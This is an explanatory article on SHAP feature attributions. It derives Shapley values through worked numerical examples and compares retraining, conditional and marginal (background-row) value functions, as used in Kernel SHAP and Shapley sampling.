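# SHAP values and how they are estimated: conditional expectations, Shapley sampling and Kernel SHAP

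## Shapley values and the problem of dividing a prediction among features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It assigns each input feature a number, which is positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. The numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, usually the model's average output. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP under that name in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP divides the prediction's difference from the baseline among the features using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

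Covert and Lee (2022), in the university lecture *Shapley values*, give the example of a model that predicts the median house price in a neighbourhood from features such as the average number of rooms, the crime rate and the distance to centres of employment. The explanation for one neighbourhood starts with a base prediction and lists how far each feature moves it, ending at the model's actual output. Such an explanation is local, meaning that it covers only one prediction, and the crime rate may matter a great deal in one neighbourhood but hardly at all in another.

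Dividing a linear model's prediction among its features does not require game theory. If $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, then $\beta_i x_i$ is a reasonable measure of feature $i$'s contribution, although Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that even this implicitly compares the feature's value with $x_i = 0$. A neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees has no coefficients that can be read this way. Its features also interact, so the effect of one depends on the values of others, and "the contribution of feature $i$" no longer has an obvious meaning.

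### Coalitions and value functions

A model here is a function $f$ that takes $d$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns one number, such as a price, a probability or a score for one class. The explained instance is the input $x$ whose prediction $f(x)$ we want to explain. A coalition is a subset $S$ of the features, the ones whose values we treat as known. The term comes from game theory, where the members are people. The value function $v(S)$ is the model output we expect when we know only the features in $S$. If $D$ is the set of all $d$ features, then $v(D)$ is $f(x)$, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the prediction we would start from with no information about this instance.

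The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the change in the expected output when $i$ is added to $S$.

A trained model does not come with a value function, so we have to choose one. The simplest choice uses one background row, a fixed input $x'$. Then $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ keep the explained instance's values and the rest, treated as unknown, take theirs from $x'$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this the single-reference value function.

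Here is a small example, small enough to work out by hand. The model has three features:

$$f(x) = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1x_2x_3$$

The model returns 12 for the explained instance $(1,1,1)$ and 0 for the background row $(0,0,0)$. Shapley values divide the difference of 12 among the three features, which form eight coalitions.

| Known features | Input to the model | $v(S)$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | (0,0,0) | 0 |
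| 1 | (1,0,0) | 4 |
| 2 | (0,1,0) | 2 |
| 3 | (0,0,1) | 0 |
| 1, 2 | (1,1,0) | 6 |
| 1, 3 | (1,0,1) | 4 |
| 2, 3 | (0,1,1) | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | (1,1,1) | 12 |

Measuring the effect of one feature at a time does not divide the prediction of 12 correctly, because the term $6x_1x_2x_3$ needs all three features. Removing each feature in turn from the full set lowers the output by 10 for feature 1, 8 for feature 2 and 6 for feature 3. These drops add up to 24, twice the prediction, because the term is counted three times. Starting with nothing and adding each feature alone gives 4, 2 and 0, which add up to 6, half the prediction, because the term is never counted.

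With a different kind of interaction, removing one feature at a time can also miss every contribution. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1". Masking either value leaves the answer at 1, so each seems irrelevant and gets a contribution of zero, although nothing else makes the answer 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko found this fault in earlier general-purpose explanation methods and addressed it by considering every subset of the features instead of only the largest ones.

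### The Shapley value as an average over orders

Suppose the features become known one after another. Each is credited with its marginal contribution to the coalition of those that came before it. In any one order these credits add up correctly, because each step begins where the previous one ended, but the split depends on who came first. Shapley's solution was to average over all the orders. In his own later account, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, lines the players up at random, with all orders equally likely, and defines the value to a player as the expected worth that this player adds to his predecessors. In symbols, with $P_i(\pi)$ for the set of features that precede $i$ in the order $\pi$:

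$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ v\big(P_i(\pi) \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(\pi)\big) \Big]$$

Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, illustrates the rule in its original setting with a parliament of 100 seats. One party has 35 seats, five others have 13 each, and passing a law takes 51 votes. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass the law and 0 otherwise. If the parties enter a room in random order, a party's Shapley value is the probability that its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The large party does this only if it enters third or fourth. If it enters second, the two parties present have only 48 seats, and if it enters fifth or later, the small parties already there have at least 52 without it. Two of the six equally likely positions therefore count, so the large party's Shapley value is 1/3. The small parties share the remaining 2/3 equally and get 2/15 each.

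The three-feature model has $3! = 6$ orders. Reading the marginal contributions off the table of values gives:

| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Each row of the table sums to 12, and so do the averages. In each order, the feature added last completes the product $x_1x_2x_3$ and is credited with the whole 6 from the interaction. Each feature is last in two of the six orders, so its average share of the interaction is 2. Feature 1 gets another 4 from its own term, and feature 2 gets another 2. Feature 3 has no term of its own, so it gets only its share of the interaction.

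### The same value as a weighted sum over coalitions

The list of orders contains repetitions. In both 2, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 1, feature 1 joins the coalition of features 2 and 3, so its marginal contribution is the same. Grouping the orders by coalition gives the form in which most papers write the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\Big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \Big]$$

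Here $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, and the sum runs over all coalitions that leave out $i$.

The two formulas agree because the weight on a coalition $S$ without $i$ is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) explains that the members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ different orders, and the $d-|S|-1$ features that come after $i$ can arrive in $(d-|S|-1)!$ orders. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the $d!$ orders in total gives the weight in the formula.

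For feature 1 in the example, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 each for {2} and {3}, and 1/3 for {2, 3}. The marginal contributions are 4, 4, 4 and 10. So

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 10 = 6,$$

as before.

When $d$ is large, each very small or very large coalition gets much more weight than each medium-sized one. A feature is equally likely to land in any of the $d$ positions, so the coalitions of each size have a total weight of $1/d$, however many there are. With 30 features, the empty coalition alone has a weight of 1/30. The same total is split among the 77,558,760 coalitions of 14 other features, so each has a weight of about one in 2.3 billion.

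### The four axioms

Other rules might also seem fair, but the usual argument for averaging over orders is Shapley's 1953 theorem that it is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies the following four conditions.

*Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to the whole, with nothing left over. Game theorists usually set $v(\varnothing) = 0$, so for them the whole is $v(D)$. A model normally predicts something other than zero when it has no information, and the amount to divide is then $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$. *Symmetry* requires equal shares for two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them. Under the *dummy* axiom, a feature whose marginal contribution is always zero gets zero. *Additivity* concerns sums: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's share must be the sum of its shares in those two. (Texts differ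 on the count. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three axioms, because its version of efficiency already rules out paying a player who adds nothing.)

The example shows how the axioms determine the answer without any averaging. The model has three terms, each of which defines its own game. In the game for $4x_1$, features 2 and 3 are dummies and get nothing, so by efficiency feature 1 gets 4. By the same reasoning, feature 2 gets 2 from the term $2x_2$. In the game for $6x_1x_2x_3$, the three features are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them 2 each. By additivity, each feature's total is the sum of its shares, which gives 6, 4 and 2 for features 1, 2 and 3.

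This works for any value function with $v(\varnothing) = 0$, whatever model it came from. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show that $v(S)$ can always be written uniquely as a sum of interaction terms, one for each subset $W$ of $S$. The term for $W$ enters the sum only when all the members of $W$ are known. Features outside $W$ are dummies with respect to this term and features inside $W$ are interchangeable, so the axioms require splitting it equally among the members of $W$. A feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. In "1 OR 1", if an unknown value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the starting prediction is 3/4 and knowing either value raises it to 1. Each value therefore has a term of 1/4, and the pair has a term of −1/4, because the second value adds nothing once the first is known. Each feature gets half of the −1/4, so its Shapley value is 1/8 instead of zero.

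Efficiency, symmetry and dummy are easy to accept as requirements of fairness, but additivity is harder to justify that way. Serrano calls it the axiom with the least normative content, a mathematical property that keeps the solution simple to compute. Additivity is still useful for models such as boosted tree ensembles, whose output is a sum over trees, because one can explain each tree separately and add the results. A 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young drops both additivity and dummy, and instead requires that a player's share depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this condition again determines the Shapley value uniquely. Lundberg and Lee rely on Young's result for their uniqueness claim. Their version of the condition, which they call consistency, requires that a feature's share not fall when the model changes so that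 the feature's marginal contributions grow or stay the same.

### Two problems the example hides

All of this starts from a table of $v(S)$, which was easy to fill in for the example because of two conditions that rarely hold in practice.

The example needed a background row because a function of three numbers has no output for "$x_1 = 1$, the rest unknown". Lundberg and Lee note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs. The choice of background row affects the Shapley values. If the row is $(0,0,1)$ instead of all zeros, the model still returns 0 for it and 12 for the explained instance, so the amount to divide is the same. But $x_3$ now equals 1 whether it is known or not, so feature 3 never changes the output, and the credit for the interaction is split between the other two features. The Shapley values become 7, 5 and 0.

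Both sets of numbers are correct, and each satisfies all four axioms for its own value function. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing properties of the game with properties of the model. With the new background row, feature 3 is a dummy in the game even though it appears in the formula for $f$. Chen and colleagues also describe a linear model in which one feature is a person's gender, coded as 0 or 1, with a background row of zeros. When they explain a man's prediction, his gender gets a Shapley value of 0 under one coding and −10 under the reverse coding in an equivalent model. The axioms determine how to divide the prediction once $v$ is fixed, but not how to choose $v$. SHAP defines $v$ as a conditional expectation, the average of the model's output over the values that the unknown features could take given the known ones.

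The other problem is the number of coalitions. Each feature is either in or out, so $d$ features have $2^d$ coalitions. Three features have 8, twenty have 1,048,576, and thirty have 1,073,741,824. Listing orders would take even longer, since thirty features can be ordered in about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ ways. At a thousand model evaluations per second, and with a single background row, computing the exact Shapley values for one prediction of a thirty-feature model would take more than twelve days. With a hundred background rows to average over, each coalition needs a hundred evaluations, and the calculation would take more than three years. Covert and Lee put the practical limit for exact calculation at around twenty features.

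Computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, as Mitchell and colleagues note, so a fast exact method for every game would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Some models, including linear models and decision trees, have enough structure to allow a shortcut. If we can run a model but not inspect it, we have to estimate the Shapley values by computing $v$ for a limited number of coalitions, such as those formed by adding features in a few randomly drawn orders.

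## From retrained models to conditional expectations

The oldest way to get $v(S)$ for a model that needs all its inputs is to train a second model on only the features in $S$. Statisticians first did this to rank the variables in linear regression, long before Shapley values were used to explain single predictions.

### Training a model for every coalition

Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, used the Shapley value to measure the importance of each predictor in a regression whose predictors are correlated. Correlation distorts the coefficients, and a predictor that should be useful can have a negative contribution to the fit. They used the Shapley value to divide $R^2$, the fraction of the outcome's variance that the regression explains, among the predictors. The value of a coalition of predictors is the $R^2$ of a regression on those predictors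 alone.

Pintér, in *Regression games*, gives an example with three predictors. (Pintér's value function is the explained variance, which is the same as $R^2$ here because the outcome has a variance of 1.)

| Predictors in the regression | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 1, 2 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3 | 0.33 |
| 2, 3 | 0.375 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.40 |

The Shapley values are about 0.02, 0.17 and 0.21, which add up to the full regression's $R^2$ of 0.40. Predictor 1 explains nothing by itself, but it gets a small share because it is correlated with predictor 2, and adding it to a regression on predictor 2 raises $R^2$ from 0.25 to 0.33.

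Others had divided $R^2$ this way before Lipovetsky and Conklin. Pintér reports that Chevan and Sutherland did so in 1991 without recognising the Shapley value, and that Stufken pointed out the connection a year later. Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, cites an earlier proposal, made by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold in 1980, to average each predictor's contribution over all orderings of the predictors.

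We can also use the models behind such a table to explain a single prediction. Let $f_S$ be the model trained on the features in $S$, and let $x_S$ be the explained instance's values for those features. Then $v(S) = f_S(x_S)$, and the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to $S$ is the difference between two models' predictions, $f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f_S(x_S)$.

The model $f_\varnothing$ has no inputs, so it can only return a constant, which with squared loss is the average outcome in the training data. Lundberg and Lee call the resulting Shapley values "Shapley regression values" and credit them to the 2001 paper, although that paper divided the $R^2$ of a whole regression. Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja (2009), in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, applied retraining to individual predictions of classifiers. They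 retrained the classifier on each subset of features, classified the instance again, and subtracted the prediction made with no features.

Retraining requires $2^d$ models. This is feasible for linear regression with a dozen predictors, since each fit takes almost no time. With twenty features there are over a million models, and training them at one minute each would take about two years. We would only have to train them once per dataset, because the same models can be used to explain every instance, but this is still infeasible for a neural network or a large tree ensemble.

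The other objection is that the retrained models are not the model we set out to explain, and a faster computer would not change that. Of the $2^d$ values in the table, only $v(D)$ comes from $f$. Chen and colleagues point out that the other models will in practice be sub-optimal and unrelated to the original model, and they find it unsatisfying to call the result an explanation of the original.

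Suppose two banks train different models on the same data. One model relies mostly on income and the other mostly on postcode, but they give a certain applicant the same score. If we train all the smaller models with the same procedure, the two tables of $v(S)$ are identical. The two explanations are then identical too, so the applicant can't tell from them which bank's model relies mostly on postcode.

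### Averaging the fixed model

Štrumbelj and Kononenko dropped retraining in their 2010 paper. They kept the original model and ran it on perturbed inputs. The features in $S$ keep the explained instance's values, the other features run through every combination of values they could take, and $v(S)$ is the average output:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|A_{\bar S}|} \sum_{y \in A_{\bar S}} f(x_S, y)$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$, and $A_{\bar S}$ is the set of all combinations of values for them. (Štrumbelj and Kononenko also subtract the average output over all inputs, so that the empty coalition is worth zero. This does not affect the Shapley values.)

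They concede that retraining had the advantage of not going through every combination of the unknown features' values. If ten features are unknown and each can take five values, a single coalition requires 9,765,625 model evaluations. They dealt with this by sampling. The number of coalitions is $2^d$ under either definition.

The formula gives every combination the same weight, however rare it is in the data. Štrumbelj and Kononenko chose this to avoid assuming that some feature values matter more than others, but it can give odd baselines. Suppose a model adds 10 to its output for customers who have filed a complaint, and one customer in a hundred has. The uniform average treats complaining and not complaining as equally likely, so this feature adds 5 to the baseline, and a customer who hasn't complained gets a contribution of −5. If we average over the actual customers instead, the feature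 adds 0.1 to the baseline, and that customer's contribution is −0.1.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, replaced the uniform average with an expected value. They started from the linear model, where a natural measure of a feature's contribution is $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$, the difference between what the feature adds to this prediction and what it adds on average. In their example, $f(x) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$ and both features are uniform between −1 and 1. For the instance $(1/2, 1/3)$ the contributions are 1 and −1. The prediction is 4, exactly the average, but only because two effects cancel. To extend the idea to models with interactions, they defined the prediction from a subset of features as the expected output of $f$ given the values of those features. (Their algorithm then assumes that the features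 are independent, which makes the expectation much easier to compute.)

A conditional expectation is also the basis of SHAP. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, first used the name "expectation Shapley values", and described retraining as a brute-force method of computing them. In their 2017 paper, they define SHAP values as the Shapley values of

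$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big],$$

where $X$ is a random input from the data distribution and $X_S$ is the part of it that belongs to the features in $S$. In words, take all the inputs that share the explained instance's values for the features in $S$, and average the model's predictions for them. With no features known, this is the average prediction over the whole population. Every value in the table now comes from $f$, so the second objection to retraining no longer applies.

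### When retraining and conditioning agree

Retraining is a brute-force way to compute SHAP values only if it gives the same answer as the definition. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) prove in *Explaining by Removing* that it does when every model is optimal, meaning that no other function of the same features has a lower expected loss on the population.

The proof is short. Let $Y$ be the outcome that the models predict. A model that sees only $x_S$ has to return the same number $c$ for every input with those values. Its expected squared error on them is

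$$E\big[(Y-c)^2 \mid X_S = x_S\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_S = x_S) + \big(E[Y \mid X_S = x_S] - c\big)^2.$$

The first term does not depend on $c$, and the second is zero when $c$ is the conditional mean. So the optimal model on $S$ predicts $E[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$. For the same reason, the optimal model on all the features is $f(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$. Averaging $f$ over the unknown features then gives

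$$E[f(X) \mid X_S] = E\big[E[Y \mid X] \mid X_S\big] = E[Y \mid X_S],$$

because averaging within small groups and then averaging those averages, weighted by group size, gives the overall average. This is exactly the prediction of the optimal retrained model.

As an example, take a population with two yes/no features that tend to go together.

| $(x_1, x_2)$ | Share of population | Average outcome |
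| --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | 40% | 10 |
| (1,0) | 10% | 20 |
| (0,1) | 10% | 20 |
| (1,1) | 40% | 40 |

The optimal model returns the last column, so its prediction for the explained instance, $(1,1)$, is 40. If only feature 1 is known, conditioning averages the predictions for people with $x_1 = 1$. Four fifths of them also have $x_2 = 1$, so the average is $0.8 \cdot 40 + 0.2 \cdot 20 = 36$. A model retrained on feature 1 alone also predicts 36, the average outcome for the same people. By symmetry, $v(\{2\})$ is 36 as well. The value of the empty coalition is 24, so each feature gets a Shapley value of 8.

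The result also holds for classifiers that output a probability and minimise cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classification. But it depends on the loss. With absolute error, the optimal prediction is a median, and an average of medians is generally not the median of the whole group. The result also depends on which output we explain. People often explain a classifier's log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, instead of its probability $p$. If the probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5 once the missing feature is known, an optimal smaller model predicts 0.7, which has log-odds of 0.85, while the average of the two log-odds is 1.10.

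### Models that are not optimal

No real model is optimal, so it matters what happens to the model's errors. Write $f(x) = E[Y \mid X = x] + e(x)$, where $e(x)$ is the model's error at $x$. Then

$$E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] = E[Y \mid X_S = x_S] + E[e(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The last term is the difference between conditioning $f$ and retraining an optimal model on $S$. It is zero if the errors average to zero among inputs that share $x_S$, but there is no general reason they should.

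Regularisation is a common source of such errors. Suppose we allow the model to use only one feature, to keep it simple. The two features predict equally well in the population above, so the training procedure could pick either one. Say it picks feature 1. The model then returns 36 when $x_1 = 1$ and 12 when $x_1 = 0$. For the explained instance $(1,1)$ it predicts 36, which is 4 too low.

| | Retraining | Conditioning |
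| --- | --- | --- |
| $v(\varnothing)$ | 24 | 24 |
| $v(\{1\})$ | 36 | 36 |
| $v(\{2\})$ | 36 | 31.2 |
| $v(\{1,2\})$ | 36 | 36 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Shapley value of feature 2 | 6 | 3.6 |

The two methods differ only when feature 2 is known and feature 1 is not. Retraining produces a new model that can use only feature 2, and this model predicts 36. Conditioning keeps the original model and averages its predictions over people with $x_2 = 1$. Four fifths of them also have $x_1 = 1$ and get a prediction of 36, and the others get 12, so the average is 31.2. Retraining therefore gives both features equal credit for a prediction that uses only one of them. Conditioning gives feature 2 less credit, but still some, because $x_2$ gives information about $x_1$.

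The equal shares in the first column don't depend on the specific numbers. If the smaller models are all optimal for their features, the error of $f$ at the explained instance enters the table only at $v(D)$. Features are interchangeable in a game where only the full coalition has a nonzero value, so symmetry and additivity require splitting the error equally. Here the error is −4, and each feature's Shapley value falls from 8 to 6. With a hundred features, each would get a hundredth of the error, even if one badly learned feature caused all of it, so this split would not help someone find out why a model went wrong on a particular input.

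When models overfit, those retrained on fewer features make their own errors. Suppose the outcome is 0 or 10 with equal probability, regardless of two continuous features, and a nearest-neighbour model predicts it by returning the outcome of the most similar training row. Suppose also that the model returns 10 for the explained instance. With only feature 1 known, conditioning averages the model's outputs over many values of feature 2, and therefore over many training rows, which gives about 5. The same happens with only feature 2 known, so each feature gets a SHAP value of about 2.5. A nearest-neighbour model retrained on feature 1 uses a single row, probably a different one, and returns 0 or 10 by chance. If it returns 0 and the model retrained on feature 2 returns 10, the Shapley values are −2.5 and 7.5, and the difference between them comes entirely from retrained models that nobody uses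 for prediction.

Fitting a new regression without a variable is still a sensible test of how useful that variable is for predicting $Y$, which is what Lipovetsky and Conklin originally wanted to know. But retraining is a poor way to explain one particular model, unless that model and all the retrained ones are close to optimal.

### The additive explanation model and its three properties

Lundberg and Lee did not present the Shapley value just as one reasonable way to divide a prediction. They argued that, within a broad class of explanations, it is the only acceptable one. The class consists of explanations with the form

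$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i,$$

where each $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The $M$ "simplified" features need not be the model's own inputs. For an image classifier, each might stand for a patch of neighbouring pixels. A function $h_x$ translates a pattern of zeros and ones back into something the model can take as input, for instance by replacing each missing patch with an average colour. Lundberg and Lee call $g$ the explanation model, and show that six existing methods, including LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction), all produce explanations of this form.

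Since $g$ is a plain sum, it cannot reproduce interactions. In the three-feature example of the previous section, the Shapley values were 6, 4 and 2 and the baseline was 0, so $g$ returns 10 when only features 1 and 2 are present, but the actual value of that coalition is 6. Lundberg and Lee require the explanation to match the model only when every feature of the explained instance is present, which is the first of their three required properties.

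*Local accuracy* means that $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$ for the explained instance, if all its features are present. When $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$, this is the efficiency axiom. A conference reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's paper thought this property too restrictive.

*Missingness* means that a feature absent from the original input gets $\phi_i = 0$. In a text classifier with one simplified feature for each word in the vocabulary, words that do not occur in the text get no credit. Missingness is easy to confuse with the dummy axiom, which concerns features that are present but never change the value. Missingness places no constraint on the attributions for a table row with no gaps.

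*Consistency*, a condition Lundberg and Lee took from Young, requires that a feature's share not fall when the model changes so that all of the feature's marginal contributions grow or stay the same. Splitting the total equally among the features fails this test. In the three-feature example, an equal split gives each feature 4. Deleting the term $4x_1$ from the model leaves the marginal contributions of features 2 and 3 unchanged, but the total drops from 12 to 8, so their shares drop to 2.67.

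Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 1 states that only one explanation model of the additive form has all three properties, and that its $\phi_i$ are the Shapley values. The proof relies on Young's theorem, which also requires symmetry. The 2016 paper lists symmetry as an axiom, but the 2017 paper omits it as redundant.

Symmetry is not redundant for the properties as written. Suppose we always credit the features in the fixed order 1, 2, 3, which gives them 4, 2 and 6 in the same example. The shares add up to 12, and missing features get no credit if we skip them. Each share is a single marginal contribution, so it cannot fall when all of the feature's marginal contributions grow or stay the same. All three properties hold, but these shares are not the Shapley values. The theorem is correct once we add symmetry back, and few people would object to symmetry, so the omission is a minor problem.

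### Uniqueness for a fixed value function

A more important limit is that the theorem, like the four axioms, applies only once $v$ is fixed. Lundberg and Lee say that only one method is possible "for a given simplified input mapping", that is, for a given $h_x$.

For the one-feature model above, retraining gives Shapley values of 6 and 6, and conditioning gives 8.4 and 3.6. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's uniform average from 2010 gives 12 and 0, because changing $x_2$ never changes the output. The model, the explained instance, the prediction of 36 and the baseline of 24 are the same in all three cases, and Theorem 1 gives no reason to prefer one pair of values to another. Lundberg and Lee accurately describe SHAP values as the unique measure that has the three properties "and uses conditional expectations to define simplified inputs", since using conditional expectations is a choice made in addition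 to the three properties.

The theorem also does not show that people want the three properties in an explanation. Another of the paper's reviewers called it contentious to claim that SHAP values are superior, and gave the example of an image filter that returns zero because the picture does not match its pattern. A person might well say that no pixel mattered, but the SHAP values may be positive for the pixels that resemble the pattern and negative for the rest.

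An argument for the conditional expectation has to come from somewhere else, and Covert and colleagues offer one based on the laws of probability. They treat $f(x)$ as an estimate of the outcome given all the features. It is then natural to read $v(S)$ as an estimate of the same outcome given only $x_S$, and these estimates should not contradict each other. If $q$ is a probability distribution over inputs, the laws of probability require

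$$q(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\; q(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S).$$

The first factor in the sum is the model's own output for a complete input, so $v(S)$ has to be the average of $f$ over the unknown features, with weights $q(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$. Covert and colleagues prove that no other extension of $f$ to incomplete inputs is consistent with $q$, and show the same for regression models. Unlike the equality with retraining, this result holds even for a bad model.

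The argument works for any $q$, so we still have to choose one. If $q$ is the real distribution of the data, the result is Lundberg and Lee's definition. The uniform average of 2010 passes the same test with a $q$ in which all features are independent and uniform, and a single background row passes it with a $q$ that puts all the probability on that row. Covert and colleagues consider the real distribution the natural choice, and it probably is for someone who wants to know what can be learned about the outcome from the features. They also accept that it can make a feature look important when the model does not use it, as with the 3.6 for feature 2, and that someone who wants to know how the model calculates its predictions may prefer another way of removing features.

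## What changes when features are assumed independent

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a conditional expectation, but the two general-purpose estimators in their paper compute something simpler. They get from one to the other in four lines (their equations 9 to 12), which look like this in the notation used here:

$$
\begin{aligned}
v(S) &= E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] \\
&= E_{X_{\bar S} \mid x_S}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \\
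&\approx E_{X_{\bar S}}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] && \text{if the features are independent} \\
&\approx f\big(x_S, E[X_{\bar S}]\big) && \text{if the model is also linear}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two lines are equal because once we fix the known features at $x_S$, only the unknown ones are left to average over. The third line is the marginal value function, which averages over the unknown features' overall distribution, whatever the known values are. It equals the conditional value function if the features are independent, since $x_S$ then gives no information about the unknown ones.

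The fourth line replaces the average with a single run of the model, in which every unknown feature takes its mean value. For a linear model this changes nothing, and the Shapley value of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$, the measure that Štrumbelj and Kononenko started from. (Lundberg and Lee pair these values with the intercept $\beta_0$ as the baseline, but then the numbers don't generally add up to the prediction. The right baseline is $\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j E[X_j]$, as in Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*.)

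For other models, the fourth line can be far off. Suppose a model returns 100 for incomes above 50 and 0 otherwise, and 90% of people earn 20 while 10% earn 220. The model's average output is 10, but its output at the mean income of 40 is 0.

Setting unknown features to their overall means relies on independence even in a linear model. If the features are dependent, a single run of the model still gives the conditional expectation, but each unknown feature must be set to its mean given $x_S$.

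### Copying values from background rows

In practice the third line is an average over background data, a set of $K$ rows that usually come from the training set. To compute $v(S)$, Kernel SHAP makes $K$ copies of the explained instance, overwrites the unknown features in each copy with the values from one background row, runs the model on all the copies and averages the outputs:

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S,\, b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big),$$

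where $b^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th background row. Shapley sampling fills in unknown features in the same way, but draws the rows at random as it goes along.

For example, suppose a model predicts a salary, in thousands of dollars, by adding a worker's age to their years of experience. The explained instance is a 60-year-old with 40 years of experience, and the three background rows are (25, 3), (40, 15) and (55, 30).

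| Known features | Inputs to the model | Outputs | $v(S)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | (25,3), (40,15), (55,30) | 28, 55, 85 | 56 |
| age | (60,3), (60,15), (60,30) | 63, 75, 90 | 76 |
| experience | (25,40), (40,40), (55,40) | 65, 80, 95 | 80 |
| both | (60,40) | 100 | 100 |

The Shapley values are 20 for age and 24 for experience. Two of the inputs used to compute them describe impossible people, a 25-year-old and a 40-year-old who each have 40 years of experience.

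We could also explain the prediction three times, with one background row each time. This gives (35, 37), (20, 25) and (5, 10) for age and experience, which again average to 20 and 24. The averages always match the result from using all the rows together, because the marginal value function is the average of the single-reference value functions and the Shapley value is additive. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, therefore call this version "random baseline" Shapley, and find it implicit in Lundberg and Lee's third line.

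When several features are unknown, their values all come from the same row, which preserves the dependence among them and removes only their dependence on the known features. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from drawing each unknown feature separately, which also removes the dependence among the unknown features and requires a stronger assumption.

The SHAP package's documentation recommends using the whole training set as background data for small problems, and either a single reference row or a summary made by clustering for larger ones. Using a single row of feature means gives the approximation in the fourth line of the chain, and using only a few rows adds further error.

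Marginal values are also called "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional values are also called "observational" or "on-manifold", where the manifold is the region in which real data lie. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) compares what each method is claimed to compute with what its algorithm computes. In that comparison, Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling are both claimed to use a conditional expectation but actually use a marginal one.

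### Two correlated features

The difference is easy to see in a model that uses only one of two correlated features. Let $f(x) = x_1$, where both features are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and let the explained instance be $(1,1)$. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $v(\varnothing)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $v(\{1\})$ | 1 | 1 |
| $v(\{2\})$ | 0 | 0.8 |
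| $v(\{1,2\})$ | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value of feature 2 | 0 | 0.4 |

The marginal and conditional versions differ only in $v(\{2\})$. The marginal version averages $x_1$ over everyone, which gives 0. The conditional version averages it over people with $x_2 = 1$. For standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, that average is $\rho x_2$, which is 0.8 here. Under the conditional version, feature 2 therefore contributes 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. In general, this value is $\rho x_2/2$, so at $(1,1)$ the two features approach equal shares as the correlation approaches 1.

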